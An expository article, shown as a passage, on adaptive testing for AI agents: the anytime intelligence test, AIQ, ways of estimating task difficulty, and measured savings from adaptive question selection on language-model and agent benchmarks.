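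But the zeros from those rounds stay in the average. A 20-minute test covers about 50 environments, so an agent that needs a second per action could score at most about 15/50, or 0.30, even if it were perfect in the other 15. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want speed to count, and they say that it matters less the longer the test runs. But its influence fades very slowly, because each environment takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. An hour of testing covers only about 53 environments and a full day about 60, so after a day this agent could still score at most about 0.42.

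Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that limits the number of steps instead of the time. They suggest running it after the timed version. An agent that does badly on the timed version but well on this one is probably able but slow.

### How it differs from a standard adaptive test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe discuss computerised adaptive testing and item response theory, and took from them the idea of adjusting difficulty to the results. Most of the other parts are different:

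| | Standard adaptive test | Anytime test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Usually the middle of the expected range of ability | The simplest environments and a very short time limit |
| Source of difficulty | Results of earlier test-takers | The program that generates the environment |
| Next item | The most informative one at the estimated ability | Any unused environment at the current complexity level |
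| After each result | A new ability estimate from all the results so far | A change in complexity level based on the latest reward |
| End of the test | A set number of items or a target precision | Whenever the evaluator chooses |
| Result | An ability estimate with a standard error | The mean reward |

The test starts at a low complexity level because it is meant for any kind of agent. An examiner of schoolchildren has a good idea of what an average child can do, but an unknown agent could be a very intelligent person or a very simple program, so there is no obvious middle level to start from. The drawback is that a strong agent has to go through easier environments first. Even with a perfect reward every time, it needs 12 environments to raise the complexity level from 1 to above 100.

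Calculating difficulty from the program avoids the need to calibrate the environments on earlier test-takers, so an environment's difficulty doesn't depend on which people or agents tried it before. For a test meant to compare people, apes and software, it's hard to say what the right calibration group would be.

However, the anytime test has no item response function, which would give the reward that an agent of a certain ability should expect at a certain complexity. Without one, an evaluator can't calculate the Fisher information of an environment, and so can't tell which environment would narrow the estimate most. The test also gives no standard error, so an evaluator can stop at any time but won't know how precise the score is. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe deriving an item response function from the environment itself as an interesting open problem. Solving it would let evaluators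 apply item response theory directly.

The anytime test differs most from adaptive tests for people in the result it reports. Those tests don't report the percentage of correct answers, because able candidates get harder questions. The anytime test reports an agent's mean reward, even though it also gives able agents harder environments.

For example, suppose there are no time limits, and a strong agent earns 0.5 in every environment up to complexity 20 and zero beyond that, while a weak agent earns 0.5 only up to complexity 5. Each reward of 0.5 raises the complexity level by a quarter, so the strong agent earns rewards in only its first 14 environments and the weak agent in only its first 8. Their scores are 0.14 and 0.08 after 50 environments, and 0.035 and 0.02 after 200. The strong agent is still ahead, but both scores fall towards zero as the test goes on, so scores from tests of different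 lengths would not be comparable.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect scores to settle above zero instead. They argue that complex environments contain many simple patterns, which even a modest agent can use to do slightly better than chance. Their argument depends on how often such patterns occur, which they say still needs to be confirmed for their measure of complexity.

*On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) later described the test's result as an aggregate of how far an agent can get in complexity and speed. Such a score would be closer to an ability estimate. But the 2010 algorithm uses the complexity level only to choose environments, and the 2010 paper treats the level as extra information to help people understand how a test went.

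### Learning within an environment and between environments

The anytime test expects the agent to learn during each episode. In another example from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, the agent moves around a grid of nine by nine cells whose opposite edges join up. Two objects called Good and Evil move around the grid, each repeating a fixed path. The reward at each step depends on the agent's distance from each of them:

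$$r = \frac{1}{d_{\text{Good}} + 1} - \frac{1}{d_{\text{Evil}} + 1}$$

In one of the simplest environments of this kind, Good always moves left and Evil always moves right. An agent can move at random until it gets a reward above 0.5, which only happens when it is in the same cell as Good. It can then stay with Good by moving left, at least until Good and Evil collide. When Evil is five cells away, the agent's reward is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

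The average reward covers the whole episode, including the time spent wandering. If two agents end up equally good at following Good, the one that finds the pattern sooner gets the higher score, so the test partly measures learning within the episode. The environment can still be treated as a single item because each episode produces one result, the average reward.

The test never gives an agent the same environment twice, because the agent could then learn its way around by rote. But the agent can still use what it learned in earlier environments. If it has discovered in one grid that Good follows a repeating path, it can look for a repeating path in the next grid, and will probably find it sooner.

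The algorithm doesn't reset the agent between environments, and it has no term for what the agent carries over. If an agent earns more in later environments, the improvement could come from earlier experience or from the longer time limit, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. This may be acceptable to an evaluator who wants to know how well an agent does across a long series of new environments, including whatever it learns on the way, but it's a problem for anyone who wants to know how able the agent was at the start.

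### Twenty people against a learning algorithm

The first trials came in 2011, and none of them used the full algorithm. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) compared 20 people with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Q-learning keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and updates it after every step. The participants were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

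Each environment was a small network of cells. Two objects, Good and Evil, moved through it by repeating the same sequence of moves from different starting cells, leaving positive and negative rewards respectively. People saw the cells as coloured squares and the objects as neutral symbols, so they had to find out which object was which. The researchers generated 20 tests at random and gave each one to a person and to Q-learning.

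These tests were not adaptive. Every test had seven environments of three to nine cells, and the number of steps rose from 20 in the smallest to 80 in the largest. The total was always 350 steps, however well the test-taker did. The researchers chose this length so that people could finish in about 20 minutes.

People earned an average reward of 0.237 and Q-learning earned 0.259, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). With only 20 people, the trial could have missed a modest difference. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from people earning about 0.05 more to Q-learning earning about 0.09 more.

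Rewards fell as the environments became more complex, with a correlation of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. When the researchers looked at each size of environment separately, the correlation was significant at all seven sizes for Q-learning but at only two for people. They suggest that complexity may have mattered less to people because nobody could reset them between environments, but say they would need more data to test this. A simpler explanation is that the 20 people differed in ability, which adds scatter and weakens a correlation, while Q-learning was the same algorithm in all 20 tests.

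The researchers had also given Q-learning an advantage by trying 400 combinations of its two settings on random environments and keeping the best one. They wrote that they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and that the test was probably not general enough to show the real difference between it and people. Longer episodes might not have improved people's results relative to Q-learning's, since Q-learning needs many steps to learn and would benefit too.

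They mainly blamed the choice of environments. Favouring simple programs produces simple patterns and leaves little room for rich interaction, social skills or building on earlier knowledge. They saw the adaptive version as a way to reach a suitable complexity level faster, but considered finding better environments more urgent. This seems right, because adapting the complexity level can find the point at which an agent starts to struggle, but it can't test abilities that the environments don't require.

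### Longer trials without people

*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) gave Q-learning far more time, with episodes of 10,000 steps in 100 three-cell and 100 nine-cell environments. It compared Q-learning with three simple agents. One moved at random, one followed Good whenever Good was in a neighbouring cell, and one, an "oracle", could foresee where Good would go next.

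In one environment with eight cells, the random agent's average reward settled at 0, the follower's near 0.5, Q-learning's at about 0.625 and the oracle's at about 0.83. Across the whole set of environments, Q-learning also eventually overtook the follower, but more slowly in the larger ones. Its reward fell clearly as complexity rose, while the other three agents' rewards barely changed. This is a reasonable check on the complexity measure, since only Q-learning had to learn.

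This trial wasn't adaptive either, because the researchers fixed the environments and the number of steps in advance. They concluded that tests derived from theory can work in practice for evaluating AI agents, and they left the anytime version for future work. In their 2013 review, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo listed the lack of adaptation among several possible reasons people had not clearly beaten the algorithms. The others included simple patterns, a narrow range of environments and the absence of social behaviour.

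### Sampling that adapts to the spread of rewards

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the original definition. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), generates environments by writing random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. Short programs are more likely to come up than long ones, so the sample favours simple environments without explicit weights. They ran each program twice, the second time with all rewards reversed, which gives random behaviour an expected score of zero.

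Legg and Veness tested six agents, mostly with 10,000 sampled programs per test. With episodes of 100,000 steps, the ranking matched their expectations. From worst to best, the agents were a random agent, one that only tracked the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a more advanced agent that builds a model of its environment and plans ahead.

Shorter episodes lowered the scores because the agents had less time to learn. The other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead. Legg and Veness think that its complex model is slow to learn but the most powerful in the end. Which agent scores best can therefore depend on episode length, which is a good reason to treat the time limit as part of the test's design.

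AIQ is adaptive in how it samples programs. Legg and Veness divided the programs into groups by length and by the symbols they contain. During the test, they estimated how much the agent's rewards varied within each group, and drew more programs from groups that were common and had variable rewards. The best number of programs to draw from a group is proportional to the group's share of all programs times the standard deviation of its rewards. Suppose short programs make up 40% of the total and their rewards have a standard deviation of 10, while long programs make up 60% and their rewards have a standard deviation of 30. Short programs should then make up 4/(4 + 18), or about 18%, of the sample.

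This made the test about four times as efficient. For one of the Q-learning agents, the share of programs with at most ten symbols fell from almost 40% to 20%, and more of the test consisted of programs of 20 to 40 symbols.

AIQ's sampling responds to the spread of an agent's rewards, whereas a standard adaptive test responds to its estimated ability. If every episode ended in success or failure, the two would partly coincide, because the variance P(1 − P) is largest when the agent has an even chance of success. AIQ weights each group's mean by that group's share of all programs, so drawing more from one group doesn't bias its estimate of the agent's average over all programs. The anytime test has no such weights, so an agent's own results determine which environments its average covers.

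Legg and Veness concluded that AIQ gives sensible results, with higher scores for agents that should be more intelligent, but that other researchers need to try it with other programming languages. They suspect that people did no better than Q-learning in the trials with Good and Evil because the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people.

They also recommend running two agents on the same programs when comparing them, so that neither benefits from an easier sample. The anytime test loses this safeguard as soon as two agents earn different rewards, because the agents then move to different complexity levels. A standard adaptive test loses it too, but its item response functions can put the results on one scale.

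## How can the difficulty of an environment be known in advance?

An adaptive test needs a difficulty value for each item before it can match items to a test-taker's ability. Evaluators can estimate difficulty from the results of earlier test-takers, calculate it from a theory of complexity, predict it from features of the task, or base it on how long people take to complete the task.

Wrong difficulty values lead the computer to choose poorly targeted items, which makes the score somewhat less precise. They also distort the score. If every task is 1 logit harder than listed, a Rasch model will underestimate every ability by about 1 logit.

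### Results of earlier test-takers

Calibration on people can use hundreds of test-takers or more, but AI evaluators usually have fewer models to test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, an archive of AI models' results on individual items that covers 11 to 252 models per dataset.

In the Rasch model, one result gives as much information about the item's difficulty as about the test-taker's ability. If evaluators knew every model's ability exactly, and all the abilities matched the item's difficulty, the standard error of the difficulty estimate would be $2/\sqrt{N}$ logits for N models, or 0.60 with 11 models and 0.13 with 252. If the 11 models were each 2 logits above or below the item's difficulty, the standard error would be 0.93.

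If every model succeeds on an item, or every model fails, the results give only an upper or lower bound on its difficulty. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) points out that the difficulty estimate then diverges to minus or plus infinity, and that this is more likely with small samples. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 models on 20,986 multiple-choice items and had to drop 8% of the items because all the generative models gave the same answer.

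Clustered abilities cause a different problem. Suppose all the models have an ability of 1 and succeed on an item 73% of the time. Many combinations of discrimination and difficulty fit this result equally well, but they make very different predictions for a weaker agent:

| Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance of success at ability 1 | Chance of success at ability −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
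| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied how badly such problems affect calibration. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language model benchmarks, simulated results under three common item response models, and compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions. The two classical methods are marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of abilities, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters at random. The other two are variational inference, which replaces the exact uncertainty with a simpler approximation, and a neural network.

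The classical methods can need too much computation on large benchmarks. The methods that scale better can produce unreliable item parameters and rankings when there are few models or their abilities aren't normally distributed. AI evaluators often have both problems, since they test few models on thousands of items, and the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered.

One check is to split the models into two groups and calibrate the items separately on each. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) did this for 14,042 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, using two random groups of 500 models, and the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. But the 1,000 models came from only 50 combinations of model family and size, so both groups contained close relatives of the same models. The result shows that 500 models are plenty for estimating difficulty in this population,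 but not that the estimates would hold for a new kind of model.

Past results can also make a defective item look hard. If an item's answer key is incorrect, a standard item response model could give the item a high difficulty. Land and Bikel searched for such errors by identifying items on which stronger models agreed with the key less often than weaker ones did. According to a consensus of strong AI models, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled.

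### Complexity of the environment

The anytime test needs no earlier test-takers, because it calculates difficulty from the environment's program. It can't use Kolmogorov complexity itself, which is not computable, partly because a short candidate program may run for ever without showing whether it will produce the right output. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that also counts running time, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapted it to environments:

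$$Kt^{\max}(\mu) = \min_p\,\bigl[\,\ell(p) + \log_2 t_{\max}(p)\,\bigr]$$

Here p is any program that generates the environment μ, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and $t_{\max}(p)$ is its longest response time over a set number of steps. A 20-bit program whose slowest response takes 1,024 computing steps scores 20 + 10 = 30. Any program with a lower score must be shorter than 30 bits and respond within $2^{30}$ computing steps. That leaves a finite number of programs to check, each for a limited time, so the measure is computable.

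An environment that is simple to describe can still be hard. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing it well is very difficult. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, explains this using chess. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. An environment with a short description always has a best policy with a fairly short description, which is to simulate every possible sequence of actions and choose the best. In chess, this policy is easy to write down but would take far too long to run.

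A complex environment can also be easy. Suppose an environment shows the agent a long random string, one bit at a time, and rewards it for repeating each bit. The string has no short description, but the best policy is just to copy it. Hernández-Orallo also considered program length an unsatisfactory guide to difficulty in the early trials with Good and Evil.

### Complexity of the agent's policy

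Hernández-Orallo instead proposed measuring the complexity of the policies that do well in an environment. The simplest version uses the length of the shortest optimal policy, but a tiny difference in reward can change that length a lot. In one example, the best policy has a complexity of 30, while a policy with a complexity of 14 does almost as well.

He therefore defined difficulty by how long a blind search for a good policy would take. The search draws policies at random, favouring short ones, and N is the number of draws needed for an even chance of finding one that is good enough. The difficulty is

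$$D = \log_2 N$$

If each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a good enough policy, N is 693 and the difficulty is about 9.4. The evaluator sets a tolerance for what counts as good enough. With a tolerance of 25%, for example, a policy's reward must be at least three quarters of the way from the average reward to the best.

Hernández-Orallo then read the relation in reverse. An agent of ability θ can try about $2^\theta$ policies, and an *environment response curve* shows the reward it should reach. If success means reaching a fixed reward and the draws are independent, the same reasoning gives a chance of success of

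$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - 2^{-2^{\theta - D}}$$

This is 0.16 when ability is 2 below difficulty, 0.50 when they are equal and 0.94 when ability is 2 above. It works as an item response function, which the anytime test lacks, and requires no data from earlier test-takers.

Hernández-Orallo tried the method on a ring of 21 cells, each containing 0 or 1. A fixed rule updated the cells at every step, while the agent moved around, changed cells and earned more reward the more 1s were near it. He generated 1,900 policies in a language with six instructions, then repeated the analysis with 9,500. The estimated difficulties for four update rules were:

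| Update rule | Best reward, 1,900 policies | Best reward, 9,500 policies | 25% tolerance, 1,900 policies | 25% tolerance, 9,500 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 4.88 | 5.44 | 3.55 | 3.68 |
| 110 | 8.90 | 12.42 | 3.10 | 8.87 |
| 122 | 8.01 | 8.73 | 7.38 | 7.55 |
| 164 | 8.81 | 10.54 | 8.34 | 9.39 |

With a 25% tolerance, rule 110 looked like the easiest environment in the smaller sample but the second hardest in the larger one. The larger sample included a better policy, which raised the best known reward from 0.74 to 0.81. The reward needed to come within 25% of the best was then about 0.75, more than any policy in the smaller sample had earned. The method can therefore badly underestimate difficulty when the best policies are rare.

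This is a serious limitation for realistic tasks such as repairing a large program, where nobody can sample a representative set of policies. Capable agents also don't search blindly. Hernández-Orallo notes that an agent that finds a fairly good policy will usually try to improve it instead of starting again, and that a measure of difficulty based on such searches would depend on the search method.

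### Features of the task

A more practical approach is to learn to predict difficulty from tasks that have already been calibrated. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) predicted the difficulty of questions from their text. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to coding agents, whose tasks involve much more than the problem statement.

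They first fitted a Rasch model to published results on four sets of coding tasks. A language model then read each task's issue text, code repository, reference solution and tests, and graded the task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires. Another model turned the text into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then trained a linear regression to predict difficulty from the grades and the embedding.

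Ge and colleagues tested the predictions on tasks they had left out of the regression. They measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Set of tasks | Agent's average success rate only | With predicted difficulties | With difficulties fitted to all the results |
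|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

Task features therefore closed 30% to 54% of the gap between ignoring difficulty and using its fitted values. Adding the repository, solution and tests to the issue text raised AUC on SWE-bench Verified from 0.786 to 0.845 with the graded features alone. On Terminal-Bench, AUC rose only from 0.789 to 0.799.

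Predictions for a new benchmark were weaker. When Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth, the graded features gave an AUC of 0.696 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 for GSO. They describe such predictions as a coarse first estimate, to be refined once some agents have tried the tasks.

AUC can also make predicted difficulties look better than they are, because it partly reflects differences between agents. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) showed this in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, using 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and 497 agents. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715, and giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.806. The table above largely avoids this problem, because its first column shows how much of the AUC comes from the agents alone.

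Krsteski and Meyer instead measured how well their predictions ranked tasks within each benchmark. The rank correlation with the fitted difficulties was 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when it didn't. These results may be modest partly because they worked from descriptions of the task and environment, without the reference solution and tests. Their most useful single kind of feature was a small language model's uncertainty about each next word in a written attempt to reason through the task.

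Predicting difficulty is attractive mainly because it takes less computation than measuring it. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that calibrating 100 tasks with ten attempts each would take about 100 million tokens (the units of text that models process), while predicting the difficulties would take 4 million. But a correlation of 0.4 is too weak for scoring an agent. At that accuracy, predictions are more useful for choosing which tasks to try first, and real results can then correct the difficulties.

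### Time people need

The time a person takes to complete a task may also help predict its difficulty. According to Ge and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that fitted difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time, so each doubling of the time adds the same amount of difficulty. If a doubling added half a logit, an eight-hour task would be 1.5 logits harder than a one-hour task.

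The relation is much weaker for individual tasks. When Krsteski and Meyer compared fitted difficulty with human time, the rank correlation was only 0.42. Some of the scatter probably comes from tasks that are slow for people but easy for software, or the reverse. Measuring human times also requires people who can do the tasks, which is expensive when a task takes an expert a day.

### Difficulty for an agent that remembers

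All four methods normally give each task one difficulty, whatever the agent did before. That difficulty may be wrong for an agent that learns. Suppose two repair tasks in the same code repository both have difficulty 0 for agents without memory. An agent that has done the first may have notes on how to run the repository's tests, which could make the second 1 logit easier. If the adaptive test still uses a difficulty of 0, it will overestimate the agent's general ability.

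If experience made every task easier by the same amount, the Rasch model could treat the change as a rise in ability. But notes about one repository help mainly with tasks in that repository, so they make those tasks easier relative to others.

Something similar can happen before a test begins, if the task was in a model's training data. Krsteski and Meyer looked at one SWE-bench Verified task for which an OpenAI audit had reported evidence of such exposure. They predicted that its difficulty would be very close to the benchmark's average, but it was about half a standard deviation easier than average for agents. This is the direction expected from exposure, though a single task is weak evidence.

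In Hernández-Orallo's theory, difficulty depends on how likely the agent is to try each policy. Experience changes those probabilities, so a new grid is easier for an agent that has already learned to follow Good than for one that hasn't, even though the environment's program is the same for both.

Evaluators could calibrate tasks on agents with memory, but each task's difficulty would then depend on which tasks came earlier. In a bank of 100 tasks, each task could come right after any of the other 99, which makes 9,900 ordered pairs, and each pair could have a different effect. Most AI item banks don't have enough results to estimate even 100 separate difficulties precisely.

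## How many trials does adaptive testing save when every run starts afresh?

Adaptive testing should work best when an AI system starts every task afresh, because its ability then stays the same throughout the test and no task affects another. Even so, the savings vary a lot. In the better results, an adaptive test is about as accurate as a random selection of twice as many tasks. Its advantage over a well-chosen fixed set is smaller and sometimes zero.

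According to Ge and colleagues, language researchers first used item response theory to score AI models in 2016. In 2024 the tinyBenchmarks method used it to pick small fixed sets of questions, and by 2025 several groups were choosing questions adaptively.

### Language models answering separate questions

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried an adaptive method called ATLAS on five benchmarks. They fitted the three-parameter model to the answers of at least 3,467 language models per benchmark, then tested 386 to 521 others. ATLAS picks each question at random from the five most informative. It stops once it has asked at least 30 questions and the standard error is 0.1 or less.

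The table compares ATLAS with 100 random questions. The ability error is the average distance from the ability estimated using the whole bank. The score error is the average distance, in percentage points, from the share of the whole bank answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Questions in bank | Questions ATLAS used | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random | Score error, ATLAS | Score error, 100 random |
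|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

ATLAS estimated ability at least as accurately as random selection did, with 11% to 59% fewer questions. It estimated the percentage score less accurately on three of the five benchmarks, and clearly so on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The ability comparison favours ATLAS somewhat, because ATLAS chooses questions for what they reveal about ability.

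ATLAS also seems to overstate its precision. If the standard errors of 0.1 were right, the average ability error would be about 0.08. It was about twice that on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and GSM8K, although part of the gap may come from using a different scoring method for the whole bank.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compares adaptive and random tests of the same length, using 192 models and 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The benchmarks test, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers truthfully. The researchers calibrated the questions on three quarters of the models, tested the rest, and repeated this for 20 random splits.

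With ten questions, the adaptive test's error was 18% to 34% lower than random selection's on three of the eight benchmarks. With 25 questions, the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random selection did at least as well as the adaptive test on five of the eight.

The researchers report that asking ten adaptive questions instead of a whole benchmark reduces the testing required by 97% to 99%. Ten random questions would reduce it just as much, but with a larger error, so comparing adaptive questions with random ones better measures what adaptation adds. For the combined score across all eight benchmarks, 25 adaptive questions were about as accurate as 55 random ones, a saving of a little over half. Beyond 100 questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

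Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used adaptive tests to follow language models during training. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models, then tested between 61 and 94 saved versions of each of six other models. They measured how well a result predicted the model's rank on a second benchmark of the same capability, and how erratically the score moved from one saved version to the next. They did not measure the error in the full score. On MMLU, their adaptive test did better than random selection on both measures with a fiftieth of the questions.

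The adaptive test mainly gave steadier scores than existing fixed sets. With 143 questions, its predicted ranks were off by 8.6 places on average, compared with 8.7 for a fixed set, but its scores fluctuated less than a third as much (5.5 compared with 17.9 on Hofmann and colleagues' index). They credit item response theory with the better predictions and adaptive selection with the steadier scores. An evaluator who mainly wants to predict results elsewhere might therefore get much of the benefit from a fixed set scored with item response theory.

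A model in training is a good candidate for adaptive testing because its ability changes so much. In a simulated training run on HellaSwag, the most informative questions were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end, so no small fixed set would suit both stages.

### Why the most informative tasks misrepresent a benchmark

Developers usually want to know the score an agent would get on the whole benchmark. An adaptive test doesn't give that score directly, because it avoids tasks that are much too easy or too hard for the agent.

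Suppose a benchmark has 60 tasks of difficulty −2, 20 of difficulty 0 and 20 of difficulty 2. Under the Rasch model, an agent of ability 0 should succeed on about 53, 10 and 2 of these respectively, for a score of 65% on the full benchmark. An adaptive test of 20 tasks would mostly use those of difficulty 0, where the agent succeeds half the time. The agent's raw score on the adaptive test would therefore be about 50%, 15 points below its score on the full benchmark.

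The usual remedy is to keep the results of the tasks the agent has tried and fill in the rest with predictions:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{j \in S} y_j + \sum_{j \notin S} P_j(\hat\theta)\right)$$

Here N is the number of tasks in the benchmark, S is the set of tasks the agent tried, $y_j$ is the result on a tried task and $P_j(\hat\theta)$ is the predicted chance of success on an untried one. In the example, the agent's 10 successes on tried tasks plus the predicted 53 and 2 on untried ones give the correct 65%.

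Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, tested this correction on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. After 20 adaptively chosen tasks, the agents' raw scores were off by 13.2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.3 for 20 random tasks. Reconstructing the full score from the same adaptive results reduced the error to 3.9 points.

But the accuracy of the reconstructed score depends on the model used to produce it. If the agent in the example had an unusual weakness and succeeded on only 42 of the 60 easy tasks, its true score would be 54%. The adaptive test would still give 65%, because it didn't include any of those tasks. A random sample would include some of them, so its score would reflect at least part of the weakness.

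Fixed sets can have the same problem. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) chose 10% of the tasks from each of four versions of SWE-bench. When they took the most informative tasks overall, the reconstructed scores were off by 17.6 points on average. The error fell to 4.1 points when they took the most informative tasks within each band of difficulty. They explain that choosing by information alone tends to select tasks that are too hard and too alike.

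Rankings lost much less accuracy than scores, with a rank correlation of 0.94 instead of 0.97. Ndzomga, who selects tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents completed, therefore recommends reporting only the agents' ranking on those tasks.

### A production agent tested 574 times

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on agents. The agent it studies answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Its developers test it on a benchmark of 519 questions, and a full run takes about three hours.

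The agent changed between runs because its developers kept changing its models, prompts and tools, not because it learned from the test. The analysis gives each run its own ability, fixed for all the questions in that run, so the usual assumptions of adaptive testing apply.

She and Lin had records of 574 runs over 52 days. They calibrated the questions on the 287 runs from the first 28 days, then used the 287 later runs to check how well each method would have recovered the full score from a subset of the questions. This design is realistic because a developer can only calibrate on past runs.

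To build a fixed set of 100 questions, they sorted all 519 by Rasch difficulty, cut the list into 100 groups of about equal size and took the middle question from each. They then blended the set's weighted success rate with the reconstructed score. The weight on the success rate was

$$\lambda = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + v/(4n)}$$

where b is the typical error of the reconstruction on earlier runs, v is the variance of results across questions and n is the number of questions in the set. With b = 0.02 and v = 0.2, the success rate would get 44% of the weight in a set of 100 questions and 76% in a set of 400. The blending made little difference here. With 100 questions it reduced the error from 2.71 to 2.65 points.

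They also tried two adaptive tests. One used the Rasch model, with a single ability. The other used a two-parameter model with several abilities, in which each question depends on its own mixture of them. The average errors in the full score, in percentage points, were:

| Questions tried | Random | Fixed, balanced by difficulty | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
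| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The adaptive test with one ability was less accurate than random selection up to 75 questions, and it became more accurate than the fixed set only at around 200. When the test is short, it has to predict hundreds of untried results from one number, based on a narrow range of questions. Prediction gets easier in a long test because the agent is almost sure to pass or fail most of the questions that remain.

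The version with several abilities was much better, because it can look for abilities that the test has not yet covered. It picks the question with the highest value of

$$P_j(1 - P_j)\,\mathbf{a}_j^\top \mathbf{I}^{-1} \mathbf{a}_j$$

where $\mathbf{a}_j$ lists how strongly question j depends on each ability and the matrix $\mathbf{I}$ holds the information collected so far. Suppose there are two separate abilities, and the test has collected 4 units of information about the first and 1 about the second. A question that depends only on the first ability, with an even chance of success, has a value of 0.25/4, or about 0.06. A question that depends only on the second has a value of 0.16 even if the chance of success is just 20%. The test therefore picks the second question, although its difficulty is a poorer match.

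Based on interpolation between the published results, the fixed set would need about 150 questions to match 100 chosen by the adaptive test, and about 290 to match 200. Random selection would need about 180 and 330, respectively. The adaptive test thus saved about a third of the questions compared with the fixed set and around 40% compared with random selection.

She and Lin built a different fixed set by grouping questions with similar histories of success and failure and taking one from each group. With 50 questions, its error was 2.77 points, slightly below the adaptive test's 2.81. But with 200 questions, the same method was less accurate than random selection.

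The developers also tried reusing past results for questions that the agent nearly always passed or failed, but this gave much less accurate scores. When they reran about 69% of the questions and reused past results for the rest, the error was 1.54 points, while even the one-ability adaptive test had an error of 0.60 with slightly fewer questions. Reusing results preserved the ranking of runs far better than the scores, and the ranking is enough for some comparisons.

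### Why the developers chose fixed sets anyway

The team deployed the fixed sets balanced by difficulty, in sizes of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. Their evaluation system runs questions in parallel, whereas each question in an adaptive test depends on the results of earlier ones. If a question took five minutes, running 200 one at a time would take almost 17 hours, compared with three hours for the full benchmark now. Adapting after each batch of questions would reduce the delay, but She and Lin didn't test this.

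With a fixed set, developers also know the workload in advance, and because every run uses the same questions, they can see which ones the new version of the agent gets wrong.

The fixed sets also needed little upkeep. She and Lin applied them, without recalibration, to 299 runs of agents from five other families, which differed in their tools, models and surrounding software. With 200 questions the error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.40 for the original agent and 1.86 for random selection. The advantage over random selection varied between families, and in some of them random selection did better at certain test lengths.

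Calibrating on a single day's 14 runs worked about as well as calibrating on all four weeks (1.41 points against 1.40, again with 200 questions). She and Lin suggest this is because the agent was fairly mature and changed little from day to day. They recommend recalibrating after major changes and occasionally running the full benchmark as a check. They did not test whether the adaptive method works as well on other agents.

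### Coding agents

Ge and colleagues tried adaptive testing on SWE-bench Verified with 30 agents that they had left out of the calibration. Each combined a language model and a scaffold that had appeared in other agents, but not together. This let Ge and colleagues predict each agent's ability before it attempted any task, by adding an estimate for the model to one for the scaffold.

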